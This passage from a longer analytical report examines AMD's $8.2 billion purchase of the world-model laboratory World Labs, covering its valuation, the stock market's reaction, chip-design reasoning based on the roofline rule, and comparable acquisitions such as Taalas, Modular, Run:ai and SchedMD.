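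World Labs' owners may also have received more than $8.2 billion on the day. The 13% rise in AMD's shares came on the eighth of the ten days, so most of the prices in the average were lower. If the shares had been flat apart from that rise, they would have traded at about $527 for seven days and $595 for the last three to average $547. The 14,978,322 shares would then have been worth $8.9 billion at the end of the period. Actual prices varied more than this, and the shares may have lost some of the gain by 13 November.

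Nvidia must have received part of what AMD paid for World Labs, unless it had already sold the stake it bought in February. AMD likewise stands to receive part of what Nvidia pays for Hugging Face.

### What $8.2 billion paid for

World Labs cost AMD about $117 million per employee, based on Huxiu's figure of about 70 employees. The companies did not give a headcount. The price per employee is a poor guide to what the employees earned, because much of the payment went to investors, but it does make the purchase look more like hiring a research team than buying a business. Huxiu cites technology analyst Patrick Moorhead as taking much the same view, that AMD was buying talent and an understanding of models.

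Investors had put at least $1.23 billion into World Labs, counting only the initial $230 million and the February round, so AMD paid at most 6.7 times what the company had raised. Some of that money was presumably unspent and now belongs to AMD. If half of the $1 billion raised in February was left, the net cost was closer to $7.7 billion.

AMD did not give a valuation when it announced its latest investment in March. The February investors must have valued World Labs at more than $1 billion, since they put in that much cash. Their gain depends on the exact valuation. An investor who bought in at a $4 billion valuation would have doubled its money in nine months, and one who bought in at $6 billion would have gained a little over a third.

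World Labs has never disclosed its revenue. Huxiu has reported both that it had none and that it had almost none. World Labs probably had some income, because it sold Marble commercially and let developers use its models through an API, but Marble had been on sale for less than a year. Nvidia offered about 86 times annual revenue for Hugging Face. For AMD to have paid the same multiple, World Labs would have needed revenue of $95 million a year.

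Xilinx was much easier to value than World Labs. It led the market for a type of reprogrammable chip, and a buyer could use its existing products and customers to estimate how long the purchase would take to pay for itself. Any estimate for World Labs depends on chips that AMD has not yet designed.

To recover the $8.2 billion, AMD would need about $14.6 billion of extra sales from those chips, because it keeps about 56 cents of each dollar of sales after direct costs. That is more than two quarters of its data centre revenue, which Huxiu's separate article about Nvidia's competitors put at $6.7 billion a quarter. By the same method, Nvidia would need only about a fifth of one quarter's sales to recover the larger sum it offered for Hugging Face. AMD's purchase was therefore a much bigger bet relative to the size of its data centre business. The sales target will become easier to reach if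 AMD's revenue grows as fast as it forecast in November.

### The risk of a write-down

AMD has to divide the purchase price among the things it acquires. It can assign a value to World Labs' cash, software, patents and perhaps its trained models, and it records the rest of the price as goodwill. US accounting rules don't count a skilled workforce as a separate asset, so goodwill includes the value of the research team, which was probably the main attraction for AMD.

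AMD must test goodwill at least once a year and write it down if the business it belongs to has lost enough value. A write-down reduces reported profit but takes no cash, and AMD's shareholders were already diluted when it issued the new shares. A write-down would mostly be a public admission that AMD had paid too much. AMD might avoid one for years even if the research failed, because companies usually test a whole division, and a growing chip division could easily gain more value than the research lost.

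According to Huxiu, the research could fail in two ways. Researchers have not settled on how to build a world model, so Atlas may turn out to be the wrong approach. General-purpose language models are getting better at 3D work and might overtake a specialised model. Huxiu also reports that people in the field say World Labs spent more than two years making demos without working out how to build a world model at all.

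These doubts matter less to AMD than they would to an investor who needed World Labs to be profitable on its own. If a different kind of model succeeds instead, AMD will still have people who can explain what that model requires from a chip, provided they stay. Losing them would be worse for AMD than backing the wrong kind of model, though a goodwill impairment test might never detect the loss.

### How the stock market reacted

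Huxiu reports that AMD's shares closed 3.61% lower on the day of the announcement, and attributes the fall to investors' doubts about the deal. Oreskovic, writing just before 6 pm in New York that day, found the shares roughly flat in after-hours trading. If AMD announced the deal after the market closed, as Oreskovic's use of after-hours prices suggests, the 3.61% fall came before most investors knew about it.

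The size of the fall also makes Huxiu's explanation doubtful. AMD was worth around a trillion dollars, so the 3.61% drop erased about $36 billion, more than four times the price of World Labs. Even if World Labs were worthless, buying it would have reduced AMD's value by less than 1%. A larger fall would make sense only if the purchase had changed investors' opinion of AMD's management or its whole strategy.

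AMD's shares fell by more than 5% at one point on 16 November, when it announced the completion. 张 attributes this to a general decline in chip stocks and calls the market's first response cautious. But investors had known the terms for seven weeks, and the only real news was that the deal had closed early. The fall of well over $40 billion in AMD's market value is therefore very weak evidence of how investors viewed World Labs.

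### Whether AMD was answering Nvidia

The full headline of TweakTown's *AMD's $8.2 billion World Labs deal is a direct answer* (2026) calls the deal an answer to Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. AMD announced its deal 25 days after Nvidia announced its own.

AMD had longer than that to respond. The possible sale of Hugging Face was public by 23 August, when Riley's *AI model hub Hugging Face exploring sale at $13B valuation* (2026) covered a report about it. Four days later, FW.MEDIA's *HUGGING FACE* (2026), a French article about Nvidia's likely price, remarked that Hugging Face's shareholders, including AMD, looked almost like a list of its potential buyers. As a shareholder, AMD may have heard about the sale even earlier. CNBC reported that AMD had been interested in Hugging Face itself.

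Five weeks is very little time to negotiate an $8.2 billion purchase of an unfamiliar company, but AMD already knew World Labs. It had invested in the company twice and worked with its engineers for a year, so it could have skipped much of the usual investigation. World Labs also bought SceniX in the summer, which suggests that the decision to sell came late. The timing is therefore consistent with TweakTown's claim.

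The deal is just as consistent with AMD's own earlier purchases. In July 2024, more than two years before Nvidia's announcement, AMD agreed to buy Silo AI, which it described as Europe's largest private AI laboratory, for about $665 million in cash (AMD, 2024). AMD said the purchase would help it develop models and software for its hardware, which is close to the aim it now gives for World Labs. On 6 August 2026, before the sale of Hugging Face became public, AMD announced the purchase of Taalas, which designs chips for inference. McCallion (2026), in *AMD to acquire another AI software firm, World Labs*, places the deal in this series of purchases. However, World Labs cost about twelve times as much as Silo AI, and AMD's habit of buying AI companies does not explain that increase.

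AMD's choice of World Labs is the strongest evidence that the purchase was not a direct response to Nvidia's Hugging Face deal. World Labs has no developer audience comparable to Hugging Face's, and owning it cannot protect AMD if Hugging Face begins to favour Nvidia's chips. AMD would need to support another model hub for that, or pay more engineers to keep Hugging Face's libraries working well on its hardware. Either would cost far less than $8.2 billion. If CNBC is right about AMD's interest in Hugging Face, AMD already wanted to own part of the AI stack above the chip before Nvidia's deal was settled. Losing Hugging Face may then have made AMD more willing to pay for World Labs, even though World Labs is not a substitute.

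World Labs fills a gap between AMD's products and Nvidia's. Nvidia already published its own models for robots and simulated environments, Cosmos and GR00T, and sold the chips and simulation software to go with them. AMD had released models for text and video but, according to Huxiu, almost nothing for machines that act in the physical world. Singal likewise sees the purchase as completing AMD's product range, and expects it to narrow Nvidia's lead only a little. When the deal closed, Su explained that AMD has to "optimize compute platforms and models together", as quoted in Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026).

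Li also had her own reasons to sell. In her post, which Dina quotes, she wrote that "without having a focused hardware effort, AI is hobbled in efficiency." World models need a great deal of computing power because they process video and many views of the same scene, and a company of 70 people has to buy or borrow all of it. Nvidia had also made independence harder by releasing Cosmos as an open-weight model. Huxiu argues that this lowered what a laboratory like World Labs could charge, since customers could get something similar free. If Huxiu is right, Nvidia helped bring about the sale by releasing Cosmos, well before it bid for Hugging Face.

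"Direct answer" is probably the wrong description of what AMD bought and why, though the Hugging Face deal may have affected when AMD bought World Labs and how much it was willing to pay. Knowing when the talks began would settle most of the question. Xilinx's shareholders received a detailed history of the negotiations before they voted on AMD's purchase of that company. AMD did not have to publish one for World Labs, because World Labs was private and AMD's shareholders did not have to vote on a share issue of less than 1% of the company.

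## What a chipmaker can learn from owning a model laboratory

Lisa Su said AMD bought World Labs because a company that builds computers for future AI needs "a deep understanding of how models are evolving" (Deutscher, 2026, *AMD acquires world model developer World Labs for $8.2B*). The best argument for this, which her statement doesn't mention, is that AMD has to settle a chip's design years before customers use it, and by then they will be running models that nobody has trained yet.

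### Chips take years, models take months

A new accelerator usually takes three or four years to go from first plans to volume production. Early in that period, the designers decide how to divide the chip between arithmetic and memory, which number formats it will handle, and how much fast memory to place beside it. A software update cannot change these decisions later.

AMD announced in June 2024 that it would release its MI400 accelerators in 2026. World Labs was then a few months old and had released nothing. It began selling Marble in November 2025 and introduced Atlas in September 2026, too late for either to affect the MI400's design. A chip that AMD starts designing now would probably reach customers around 2030.

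World Labs' researchers cannot know what they will be training in 2030, but some features of models change more slowly than the models themselves. The researchers know whether memory or computing speed limits their models first, whether their results stay good with 4-bit numbers, and how much longer their users want scenes to be. Chip architects also test designs in simulation before making them, and an unreleased model is a better test than one the public has had for a year. AMD could therefore make a better-informed guess about what future models will need, though it could still be wrong.

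The benefit to software could come much sooner. If AMD's engineers see a model six months before its release, they can have fast ROCm routines ready at launch for chips that customers already own.

### What Marble and Atlas do

A Marble user supplies a text description, some pictures or a rough 3D layout, and gets back a scene to move around in. Marble stores the scene as Gaussian splats, soft-edged coloured blobs that each have their own position, size, direction and transparency. Ordinary graphics hardware can draw these quickly from any angle, so most of the demanding computation happens once, when Marble creates the scene. Radiance Fields' *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas* notes that Atlas's 3D output uses the same representation.

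Atlas can also produce images and video directly. According to World Labs' September announcement, *Atlas* (2026), the model accepts text, images, camera positions and depth maps, which record how far each pixel is from the camera. It treats a video as a series of images. To make a view from a new position, Atlas starts with random noise and removes it over repeated passes, guided by all the earlier images. It then adds the finished view to those images to help guide the next one.

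Atlas makes up less of a scene when it has more photographs to work from. In one of World Labs' examples, a single ground-level photo produced an aerial view with an accurate garden and made-up surroundings. A second photo added the real cottage next door, and a third added the main house. Made-up surroundings may be useful to a game designer, but a doorway that doesn't exist could spoil a simulation of a real warehouse.

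Atlas went on general release on 12 November, the day before AMD completed the purchase. World Labs' technical report, *Atlas* (2026), followed on 8 December and gives the model's size as 14 billion parameters. The training sequences held up to 128 views of 1280 by 720 pixels.

World Labs itself ran the comparisons in its September announcement. In one test, each model received several photographs with their camera positions and had to estimate the 3D location of every pixel. Atlas's average relative error was 2.5%, against 2.9% for the best of five open-source models built for this task. World Labs reran all five under the same conditions, which is fairer than copying scores from different papers, but World Labs also chose those conditions. Atlas had the lowest error on six of the seven datasets. On KITTI, a dataset of street scenes filmed from a car, it led only narrowly, with an error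 of 6.00% against 6.02%.

The other comparison was less even. Outside raters judged how well models followed a planned camera movement, starting from one image. They preferred Atlas to Google's Gemini Omni Flash 81% of the time, and to four other video models between 75% and 94% of the time. But Atlas received the exact camera path as numbers, while its rivals, which do not accept camera positions, received a description in words. The result is good evidence that numerical control helps a user who wants a precise shot, but weaker evidence that Atlas draws better views. World Labs acknowledges that better prompts might have helped some of the other models.

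### SceniX and robot training

*Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (Li, Li and Casado, 2026), a conversation about the SceniX purchase, covers a way of training robots called real-to-sim-to-real. Developers film a real place and turn the recording into a simulation. They train a robot's control program in the simulation, where mistakes break nothing, and then load it onto a real robot. Yunzhu Li is a co-founder of SceniX and an assistant professor at Columbia University. Martin Casado works for Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in World Labs.

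A robot that only has to cross a room mainly needs to know the room's shape, but one that has to open a drawer needs to train in a simulation where the drawer slides and resists. World Labs says Atlas helps build such simulations, including ones with jointed and soft objects, from a few recordings. Developers can then change the lighting, the objects or the robot's movements to produce more training examples. The published demonstrations look promising, but the important test is how often a robot trained this way succeeds with real objects it has not encountered before.

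This work could inform two kinds of AMD product. Training in simulation mixes physics calculations, graphics and neural networks, all of which run on data centre GPUs. The finished control program must run on a small chip inside the robot, with a tight power limit and often only milliseconds to respond. Deutscher notes that AMD already sells chips for this purpose, including the Ryzen AI Embedded X100 series and the reprogrammable chips it acquired with Xilinx.

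### How a model's structure sets its hardware needs

An accelerator needs to fetch numbers from memory before it can do arithmetic on them, and either step can hold it up. Engineers estimate which one will with the roofline rule:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic rate) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can read per second. Operations per byte is the amount of arithmetic the program does with each byte it reads.

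AMD's MI355X, launched in 2025, can do about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and read 8 terabytes a second from memory, or about 625 operations for each byte read. A program that does fewer operations per byte spends most of its time waiting for memory, while one that does more is limited by the chip's arithmetic units.

The insurer's language model from the first section has 70 billion parameters of one byte each. To produce a token for one user, the chip reads every parameter and does one multiplication and one addition with it, which is two operations per byte. The rule gives 8 × 2 = 16 trillion operations a second, about 0.3% of the chip's peak. The user gets at most 114 tokens a second, and doubling the number of arithmetic units would not raise that limit. Serving thirty users together raises the number of operations per byte to 60, which still leaves about nine tenths of the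 arithmetic capacity idle.

Atlas processes a whole view at once. Suppose one token covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels, a common choice in image models. A view of 1280 by 720 pixels then contains 3,600 tokens, and each denoising pass uses every parameter for all of them. At one byte per parameter, that is 7,200 operations per byte, far above 625. The arithmetic for one pass takes about 20 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate, while reading the 14 billion parameters takes less than 2. Fewer denoising passes would make Atlas faster but would not change the number of operations per byte.

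The table also includes the MI455X, from the MI400 family, . AMD has announced figures of 20,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and 19.6 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth for this chip. The speeds in the table are upper limits, in trillions of operations per second, and include only the work done with the model's parameters.

| Task | Operations per byte | MI355X | MI455X | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
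| Language model, one user | 2 | 16 | 39 | 2.45 times |
| Language model, thirty users | 60 | 480 | 1,176 | 2.45 times |
| View model, one view | 7,200 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 4 times |

The new chip improves the view model's limit much more than the language model's because AMD quadrupled the arithmetic rate but raised memory bandwidth only 2.45-fold. A designer who expected customers to generate mostly text for a few users at a time would want to spend more of the budget on bandwidth, while one who expected them to generate scenes could accept slower memory.

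A chip with slower memory would still need as much of it. Atlas saves intermediate results for every earlier view to avoid recomputing them. If it has the same dimensions as Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Wan video model, with 40 layers and 5,120 numbers per token in each, the saved results for 128 views would fill about 190 gigabytes at one byte per number. The MI355X has 288 gigabytes, enough for one such user but not two. Comparing a new view with all the saved results would also take about 13 times as much arithmetic as applying the model's parameters to it. Atlas may store its results more compactly, and World Labs' engineers could tell AMD's designers whether it does.

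Training methods also affect how much work the hardware must do. World Labs trains Atlas on a noisy and a clean copy of each view, so that training resembles how the model will be used. This roughly doubles the arithmetic in each training step, and AMD would want to know whether the team expects to keep using this method.

Most of this calculation needs only a parameter count and an image size, which Nvidia's engineers can also find in the technical report. World Labs plans to release Atlas's code and parameters in early 2027, which would let anyone measure its exact hardware requirements. AMD's advantage is the team's unpublished work, including failed experiments.

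### Evidence from Google and Nvidia

Google has the longest record of designing chips and models together. Its AI researchers developed bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with the range of a 32-bit number but less precision, and Google built it into its second TPU, announced in 2017. The format worked so well for training that Nvidia and AMD later adopted it. In 2023 Google's engineers reported that the TPU v4 included special units for the large lookup tables in recommendation systems. The units took up about 5% of the chip's area and power and made models that relied on such tables run five to seven times faster. Google could commit that space with some confidence because it knew how much its own services would use those models.

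Google says its Gemini researchers now take requests for hardware features directly to the TPU engineers. It is hard to tell how much this has contributed to Gemini's success, since Google also has plenty of money, data and chips. Google can also design chips for its own needs, while AMD has to satisfy customers whose models may be very different from Atlas. The lookup-table units would have been a much riskier choice for a company that did not know who would buy the chip.

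Like AMD, Nvidia sells chips to outside customers, and it also develops several families of models. Cosmos generates and predicts video of physical scenes, GR00T controls humanoid robots, and Nemotron works mainly with language. In 2025 Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter language model on 10 trillion tokens using its own 4-bit number format. The model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for a version trained with 8-bit numbers. The result gave customers evidence that they could train models with the faster 4-bit arithmetic without losing much quality.

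That experiment came after Nvidia had built 4-bit arithmetic into its Blackwell chips, so it could not have influenced the decision to include the feature. It did help Nvidia sell the feature and perhaps improve the next version. Rubin CPX, which Nvidia announced in September 2025, is closer to what AMD hopes for. Nvidia designed it for reading very long inputs and generating video, and gave it a lot of arithmetic capacity and a cheaper, slower kind of memory. By the roofline rule, that balance suits such work. The Cosmos team may have influenced the design, but so may customers who generate video, and Nvidia has not published enough to tell which mattered more.

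Owning models could also help AMD sell chips. Parv Sharma of Counterpoint Research, whom Singal quotes, thinks World Labs could help AMD narrow its software gap by giving it models and platforms of its own, like Nvidia's Cosmos, GR00T and Isaac robot simulation software. A customer might then buy AMD's chips because Atlas runs well on them, even if AMD's chip designers learned nothing from World Labs.

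### Taalas and chips built for one model

AMD's other large AI purchase of the autumn, Taalas, fits chips to models much more closely. Founded in Toronto in 2023, the company builds a particular model's parameters into a chip's circuits. 박 (2026) reports in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* that AMD completed the deal on 17 November, four days after closing the World Labs purchase. The price was about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, including up to $1.4 billion that AMD will pay only if Taalas meets certain conditions.

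Taalas builds a model's parameters into the chip's circuits, so the chip does not have to fetch them from memory. *AMD Buys Startup Taalas To Bake AI Models Straight Into Silicon* (Lilly, 2026) describes this as bypassing the memory bandwidth bottleneck. Taalas said in early 2026 that its first chip, built for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, produced about 17,000 tokens a second for one user. An MI455X running the same model at one byte per parameter could not exceed 2,450, because it would have to read 8 gigabytes for every token. The comparison somewhat favors Taalas, because it had compressed many of the parameters to 3 bits, which reduced accuracy somewhat, and a GPU would also run faster with smaller parameters. Even so, a sevenfold gap would be hard to close with a general-purpose chip.

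That speed makes the chip less flexible. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and a chip with an outdated model in its circuits is worth very little. Taalas said it could turn a new model into a chip in about two months by changing only a few of the chip's layers. That is quick for a chip, but an owner would still need the model to stay useful for at least a year to recover the cost. A laboratory could help AMD judge which models will last that long.

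Atlas would be an odd first choice to build into fixed circuits. It spends little of its time reading parameters, so removing that step would save little, although fixed circuits might still do the arithmetic with less power. Taalas's method suits small language models that answer one user very quickly. AMD plans to use the technology alongside its Instinct GPUs, which would let customers keep general-purpose chips for models that change often.

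### Whether a partnership would have been enough

AMD was already learning from World Labs through joint engineering work that began in 2025. It had also invested in the February round, which Deutscher says valued the laboratory at $5 billion. Chipmakers also get advice from customers they don't own. OpenAI, which runs far more models for far more users than World Labs does, gave AMD feedback on the design of the MI400 family.

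Ownership should still let AMD and the laboratory share information more openly. Nvidia was also an investor in World Labs, so AMD had reason to be careful about showing its chip plans there. OpenAI is designing its own chip with Broadcom and may not want to tell AMD everything it has learned. Researchers on AMD's payroll can see unfinished designs and argue about them with the architects. AMD can also ask them to run experiments that would help chip designers but would not improve the next version of Atlas. An independent laboratory short of computing power would be slow to run such experiments.

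Neither company has given an example of something the partnership could not deliver. When World Labs announced the sale, it said that it wanted to get "closer to the hardware" and that the two teams were a natural fit. When an interviewer asked Fei-Fei Li on 7 December what AMD had seen in World Labs, she replied, "You'd have to ask Lisa" (Hinchliffe, 2026, *Fei-Fei Li is settling into AMD*). Li had been in the job for only a few weeks, so it was too early to expect results. But AMD had a year of joint work to draw on when it explained the purchase, and one specific example would have made its argument much stronger.

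For now, access to chip plans and control over experiments seem to give ownership a modest advantage over a good partnership. Keeping World Labs from another buyer may have mattered as much, because AMD could have lost the relationship if Nvidia or a cloud company had bought the lab.

### How typical World Labs' models are

Owning a laboratory can also bias a chipmaker toward that laboratory's needs. If AMD's designers hear about Atlas's requirements every week, they may give them more weight than Atlas's share of future sales justifies. Most AI chips today run language models, and the largest of those are too big for one accelerator, so their speed depends heavily on the links between chips. Atlas has 14 billion parameters and fits easily on one accelerator, so running it teaches AMD little about those links, though training it probably teaches more.

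The design of Atlas is fairly conventional. World Labs describes it as a blend of language and video models that consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, which modern accelerators already do well. *ArgsWorld* (2026) describes another group's 3D model, which takes the same broad approach but generates eight views at a time, so the chip does even more arithmetic for each parameter it reads. The group timed its model on an Nvidia chip, a small example of the habit of using Nvidia hardware that AMD is trying to break.

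Other researchers may take world models in a different direction. Yann LeCun, whose company AMI Labs is a rival of World Labs, has long argued that a model should predict an abstract summary of what will happen next instead of every pixel. Such a model would process far fewer tokens per scene, and a chip designed around Atlas might have the wrong balance for it. Li has said there is room for "more than one type of hardware and more than one type of models". AMD's range already reflects that view to some extent. It sells GPUs and small chips for robots, and may soon sell Taalas's single-model chips, so World Labs' advice could shape one product without distorting the rest.

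General-purpose models are a bigger threat to Atlas. In World Labs' own results, Atlas beat models designed only for 3D reconstruction, even though it does many other tasks. A broader model from Google or OpenAI, trained with more computing power, might beat Atlas in the same way. Atlas's wide lead in the camera test could also shrink quickly if Google let Gemini accept camera positions as numbers.

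Li answers, in the post that Oreskovic quotes, that "language alone isn't sufficient". Sharma likewise argues that world models have to understand geometry, physics and time. Both are good replies to the view that a text-only model will take over, but they are weaker against models like Gemini Omni Flash, which already generates video.

If a general model wins, AMD's loss depends on how that model makes a scene. If it generates views by removing noise from thousands of image tokens at once, it will need much the same hardware as Atlas, and AMD's designers will have prepared for the right kind of work. But language models can also make a scene by writing code that places each wall and chair in ordinary 3D software. The accelerator would then produce text one token at a time, so memory bandwidth would matter most, and the extra arithmetic capacity that suits Atlas would mostly go unused.

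## Purchases of compilers and cluster software

World Labs' advice may improve the chips that AMD sells around 2030. A compiler can help much sooner, because it affects how much work a customer has to do to run an existing model on another maker's chip. A company with thousands of chips also needs software to divide them among its jobs. Qualcomm bought a compiler company, Modular, in 2026, and Nvidia already owned two makers of cluster software, Run:ai and SchedMD.

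### Qualcomm's purchase of Modular

Qualcomm (2026) announced on 24 June that it had agreed to buy Modular. Chris Lattner and Tim Davis started the company in 2022 after working on Google's TPU chips, according to *Qualcomm Buys Buzzy Chip Startup Modular for Nearly $4 Billion*. Qualcomm expected to pay up to 19.2 million of its own shares, worth about $3.9 billion at the previous day's closing price (ANI, 2026, *Qualcomm Acquires AI Software Firm Modular for $4B*). Qualcomm (2026) completed the purchase on 29 July and made Lattner an executive vice president in charge of advanced AI software.

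Modular had about 130 employees and had raised about $380 million, according to Converge Digest (2026). Qualcomm therefore paid about ten times what investors had put in, and about $30 million per employee, a quarter of what AMD paid per employee at World Labs. Investors had valued Modular at $1.6 billion in its last funding round, in September 2025.

Qualcomm earns most of its money from chips for phones and wants to sell more to data centres. It has a harder software problem there than AMD, because few developers have written data centre programs for its chips.

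### One multiplication on two chips

Modular has two main products. MAX is software that compiles and runs models, and Mojo is a programming language that looks like Python but gives the programmer close control of the hardware. NAND Research's *Qualcomm Acquires Modular for its Hardware-Agnostic AI Software Layer* describes them as a way to run models on many kinds of chip without rewriting the code for each one.

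Suppose the insurer's model multiplies a 4,096-by-4,096 table, with one row for each token of a claims file, by a parameter table of the same size. In the model's code, this is a single line that doesn't mention any chip. The compiler records it as one step in a graph of the whole model, along with the table sizes and number format, and can then merge the multiplication with the steps that follow.

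A routine written in Mojo does the multiplication. The result contains 16.8 million numbers, and each depends on a full row of the first table and a full column of the second. If the chip fetched the row and column separately for each one, it would read 137 billion numbers. The routine divides the result into square tiles, here 128 by 128, and fetches the 128 rows and 128 columns for each tile only once. This cuts the reading to about 1.1 billion numbers.

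Tiles help on every accelerator, but the best way to process them varies by chip. The table compares Nvidia's H100 with AMD's MI300X, assuming each processing unit works on one tile at a time.

| | Nvidia H100 | AMD MI300X |
|---|---|---|
| Processing units | 132 | 304 |
| Threads that run in step | 32 | 64 |
| Fast local memory per unit | 227 KB | 64 KB |
| Rounds needed for 1,024 tiles | 8 | 4 |
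| Average share of units busy | 97% | 84% |

The MI300X does worse on the last line because its fourth round has only 112 tiles left for 304 units. Tiles of 128 by 64 would keep 96% of the units busy but would require reading about 50% more data, so an engineer has to measure which tile size is faster.

Local memory causes a bigger difference. The routine loads each tile's data in slices of about 32 KB and is meant to fetch the next slices while it multiplies the current one. An H100 unit has room for seven slices and an MI300X unit has room for two. A routine that holds four slices in local memory would run well on the H100 but would not fit on the MI300X.

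Mojo lets programmers leave the tile size and the number of slices open, and the compiler fills in values for each chip. Much of the routine can then stay the same across chips, but the instructions that copy data and multiply small blocks still differ, so Modular's engineers write those parts separately. The compiler produces machine instructions directly for the MI300X, while for the H100 it produces an intermediate code called PTX, which Nvidia's software turns into machine instructions.

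The insurer's developers can therefore write their model once only because Modular's engineers have added support for each chip. As with Hugging Face's libraries, whoever assigns the engineers decides which chips are supported first.

### Why a challenger gains more from portable software

Portable software makes it easier for customers to leave any chipmaker, which hurts the one with the most customers. In a hypothetical market of 100 customers, 90 use the leader's chips and 10 use a challenger's. If portable software leads one in ten of each group to switch to the other, the leader falls to 82 customers, a drop of about 9%, while the challenger grows to 18, a gain of 80%.

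The same software also helps other challengers. A customer who uses Modular to leave Nvidia today is more likely to buy from AMD than from Qualcomm, because AMD sells far more data centre accelerators. Qualcomm could have paid Modular to support its chips without spending $3.9 billion, but owning the company also lets it make sure that Modular puts those chips first.

In June, Qualcomm described Modular's developer community as "vendor-neutral" and said the purchase would enable "optimal day-zero performance" on its own new AI hardware. When the deal closed, Qualcomm promised that Modular would stay committed to an open system and that its software would run well on CPUs, GPUs and custom chips. It did not name any competitor's chips or say how soon Modular would support new ones.

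Qualcomm has a good reason to keep Modular working well on Nvidia's chips, because most developers start with those chips and are unlikely to adopt a tool that runs badly on hardware they already own. Qualcomm has less reason to help AMD, which competes with it for customers who want to leave Nvidia. Worse support for AMD's chips would therefore be an earlier warning sign than worse support for Nvidia's.

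AMD and Nvidia could also weaken Modular's neutrality. Compiler engineers need a chip's specifications and test machines months in advance to support it on the day it goes on sale. Modular's engineers now work for a competitor, and neither company will want to show them an unreleased design. Modular could therefore be late to support AMD's and Nvidia's chips even if Qualcomm keeps its promise.

### Nod.ai and the state of AMD's software

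Almost three years earlier, in October 2023, AMD agreed to acquire the compiler company Nod.ai for an undisclosed price. Nod.ai's engineers were major contributors to the open-source compiler projects IREE and Torch-MLIR. AMD's aim was similar to Qualcomm's, but it mainly wanted the team to improve software for its own chips. Nod.ai's co-founder Anush Elangovan went on to lead AMD's AI software work.

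Buying Nod.ai did not quickly fix AMD's software. More than a year later, in December 2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that during five months of testing the MI300X, it needed repeated help from AMD's engineers to get around bugs in training. A compiler team can't repair every library and driver around the compiler, and Qualcomm has fewer libraries and drivers to build on than AMD had.

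AMD's software has since improved a lot. PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang run on ROCm. PyTorch's compiler can also generate code for AMD's GPUs through Triton, an open-source language that supports Nvidia's GPUs too, so most ordinary PyTorch models need little or no rewriting. The remaining problems are mostly with new or unusual routines, which programmers tend to write and tune for Nvidia first.

AMD engineers have also built an open-source cluster scheduler, described in *Spur* (Tyagi, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It accepts many of the same commands as Slurm, the scheduler that Nvidia acquired with SchedMD. Spur can run a training job across several servers, take account of how the GPUs are connected, and switch to a backup controller within about three seconds of a failure. In July, it still did not fully support Slurm's more advanced administrative commands.

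Spur is a small example of how a company can favour its own chips without excluding those of other vendors. Tyagi and colleagues call its device management vendor-agnostic, and it can schedule Nvidia's GPUs if the server has a file describing them. If that file is missing, Spur detects AMD's GPUs automatically but returns an "unsupported vendor" error for other vendors' GPUs. An administrator can fix this easily, but it is an extra step for customers with Nvidia chips.

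### Run:ai and the sharing of accelerators

Run:ai's software decides which jobs get which accelerators in a cluster that uses Kubernetes, a common system for running programs across many servers. The basic Kubernetes scheduler places parts of a job one at a time. Saturn Cloud's *KAI Scheduler* explains that this works badly for training, where all the parts must start together. If 16 accelerators are free and two jobs need 12 each, the basic scheduler might give eight to each, and neither could start. Run:ai's scheduler would give 12 to one job and make the other wait.

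The software also enforces quotas. A company could guarantee its researchers half of its accelerators and lend idle ones to other teams until the researchers need them. For small inference jobs, Run:ai can divide one accelerator among several programs and stop them from using each other's memory.

*NVIDIA Hands Run:ai to the Open Source Community* (Smith, 2026) cites a survey in which 86% of businesses with their own GPUs said they used half or less of the chips' capacity. Raising use from 50% to 75% would let a customer do the same work with a third fewer chips. Nvidia can still benefit, because higher use makes each of its chips better value than a competitor's, and while chips are scarce it can sell other buyers the chips these customers no longer need.

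Nvidia completed its purchase of Run:ai at the end of 2024, after competition reviews in the United States and Europe. Goodtech's *NVIDIA libère Run:ai* puts the price at €735 million. At the time, Run:ai's software worked only with Nvidia's GPUs. The company's founders said they would make it open source, which would allow the rest of the industry to use it.

Nvidia took more than 21 months after the purchase to fulfil the promise. It released the scheduler as KAI Scheduler in April 2025 (insideHPC, *NVIDIA Open Sources Run:ai Scheduler*, 2025). Most of the remaining features required a commercial licence until 13 October 2026, when Nvidia opened the whole platform (Nvidia, 2026).

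Support for other makers' chips is also partial. The project's documentation, *KAI Scheduler*, says that the scheduler can assign GPUs from Nvidia or AMD through a standard Kubernetes feature. But Smith reports that Nvidia replaced Run:ai's original method for splitting a single GPU with a method built into version 13.4 of CUDA, which runs only on Nvidia's chips. An AMD customer can therefore use the scheduler but not the GPU-splitting feature, which Smith describes as one of Run:ai's most popular. AMD's own Spur is not a full substitute, because its "fractional allocation" divides a server's eight GPUs among jobs but gives each job whole GPUs.

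### SchedMD and the Slurm scheduler

Slurm does a similar job for supercomputers and large training clusters. A user requests a number of servers and accelerators for a set time, and Slurm decides when and where the job starts. If a job needs 64 servers but only 50 will be free for the next three hours, Slurm can reserve all 64 for later and run a two-hour job on some of the free ones in the meantime. Techzine notes that Slurm can also place tasks that exchange a lot of data close together, which matters in training because accelerators spend much of their time passing results to each other.

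Nvidia bought SchedMD, the company that maintains the cluster software Slurm, in December 2025. SchedMD said its software helps run about 60% of the world's supercomputers. Meta, Mistral and Anthropic use it for some of their work (Cherney and Nellis, Reuters, April 2026). Slurm is free, and SchedMD earned money from support and training. In its announcement, Nvidia promised to keep Slurm open-source and "vendor-neutral" and to support clusters with hardware from different makers. It also promised SchedMD faster access to new systems, so that users of Nvidia's own platform could get more from their clusters.

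Five people in AI and supercomputing told Cherney and Nellis that they feared Nvidia would subtly favour itself, for example by writing updates for its own chips before AMD's. Some of them cited Bright Computing, a maker of cluster management software that Nvidia bought in 2022. They said its software still worked with other companies' chips but ran slower on them unless customers did extra work. Nvidia dismissed the claim and said the software supports "nearly any CPU or GPU-accelerated cluster". That reply addresses compatibility but not speed. The critics were anonymous and gave no measurements, so their account is better evidence of why people are worried than of what Nvidia did.

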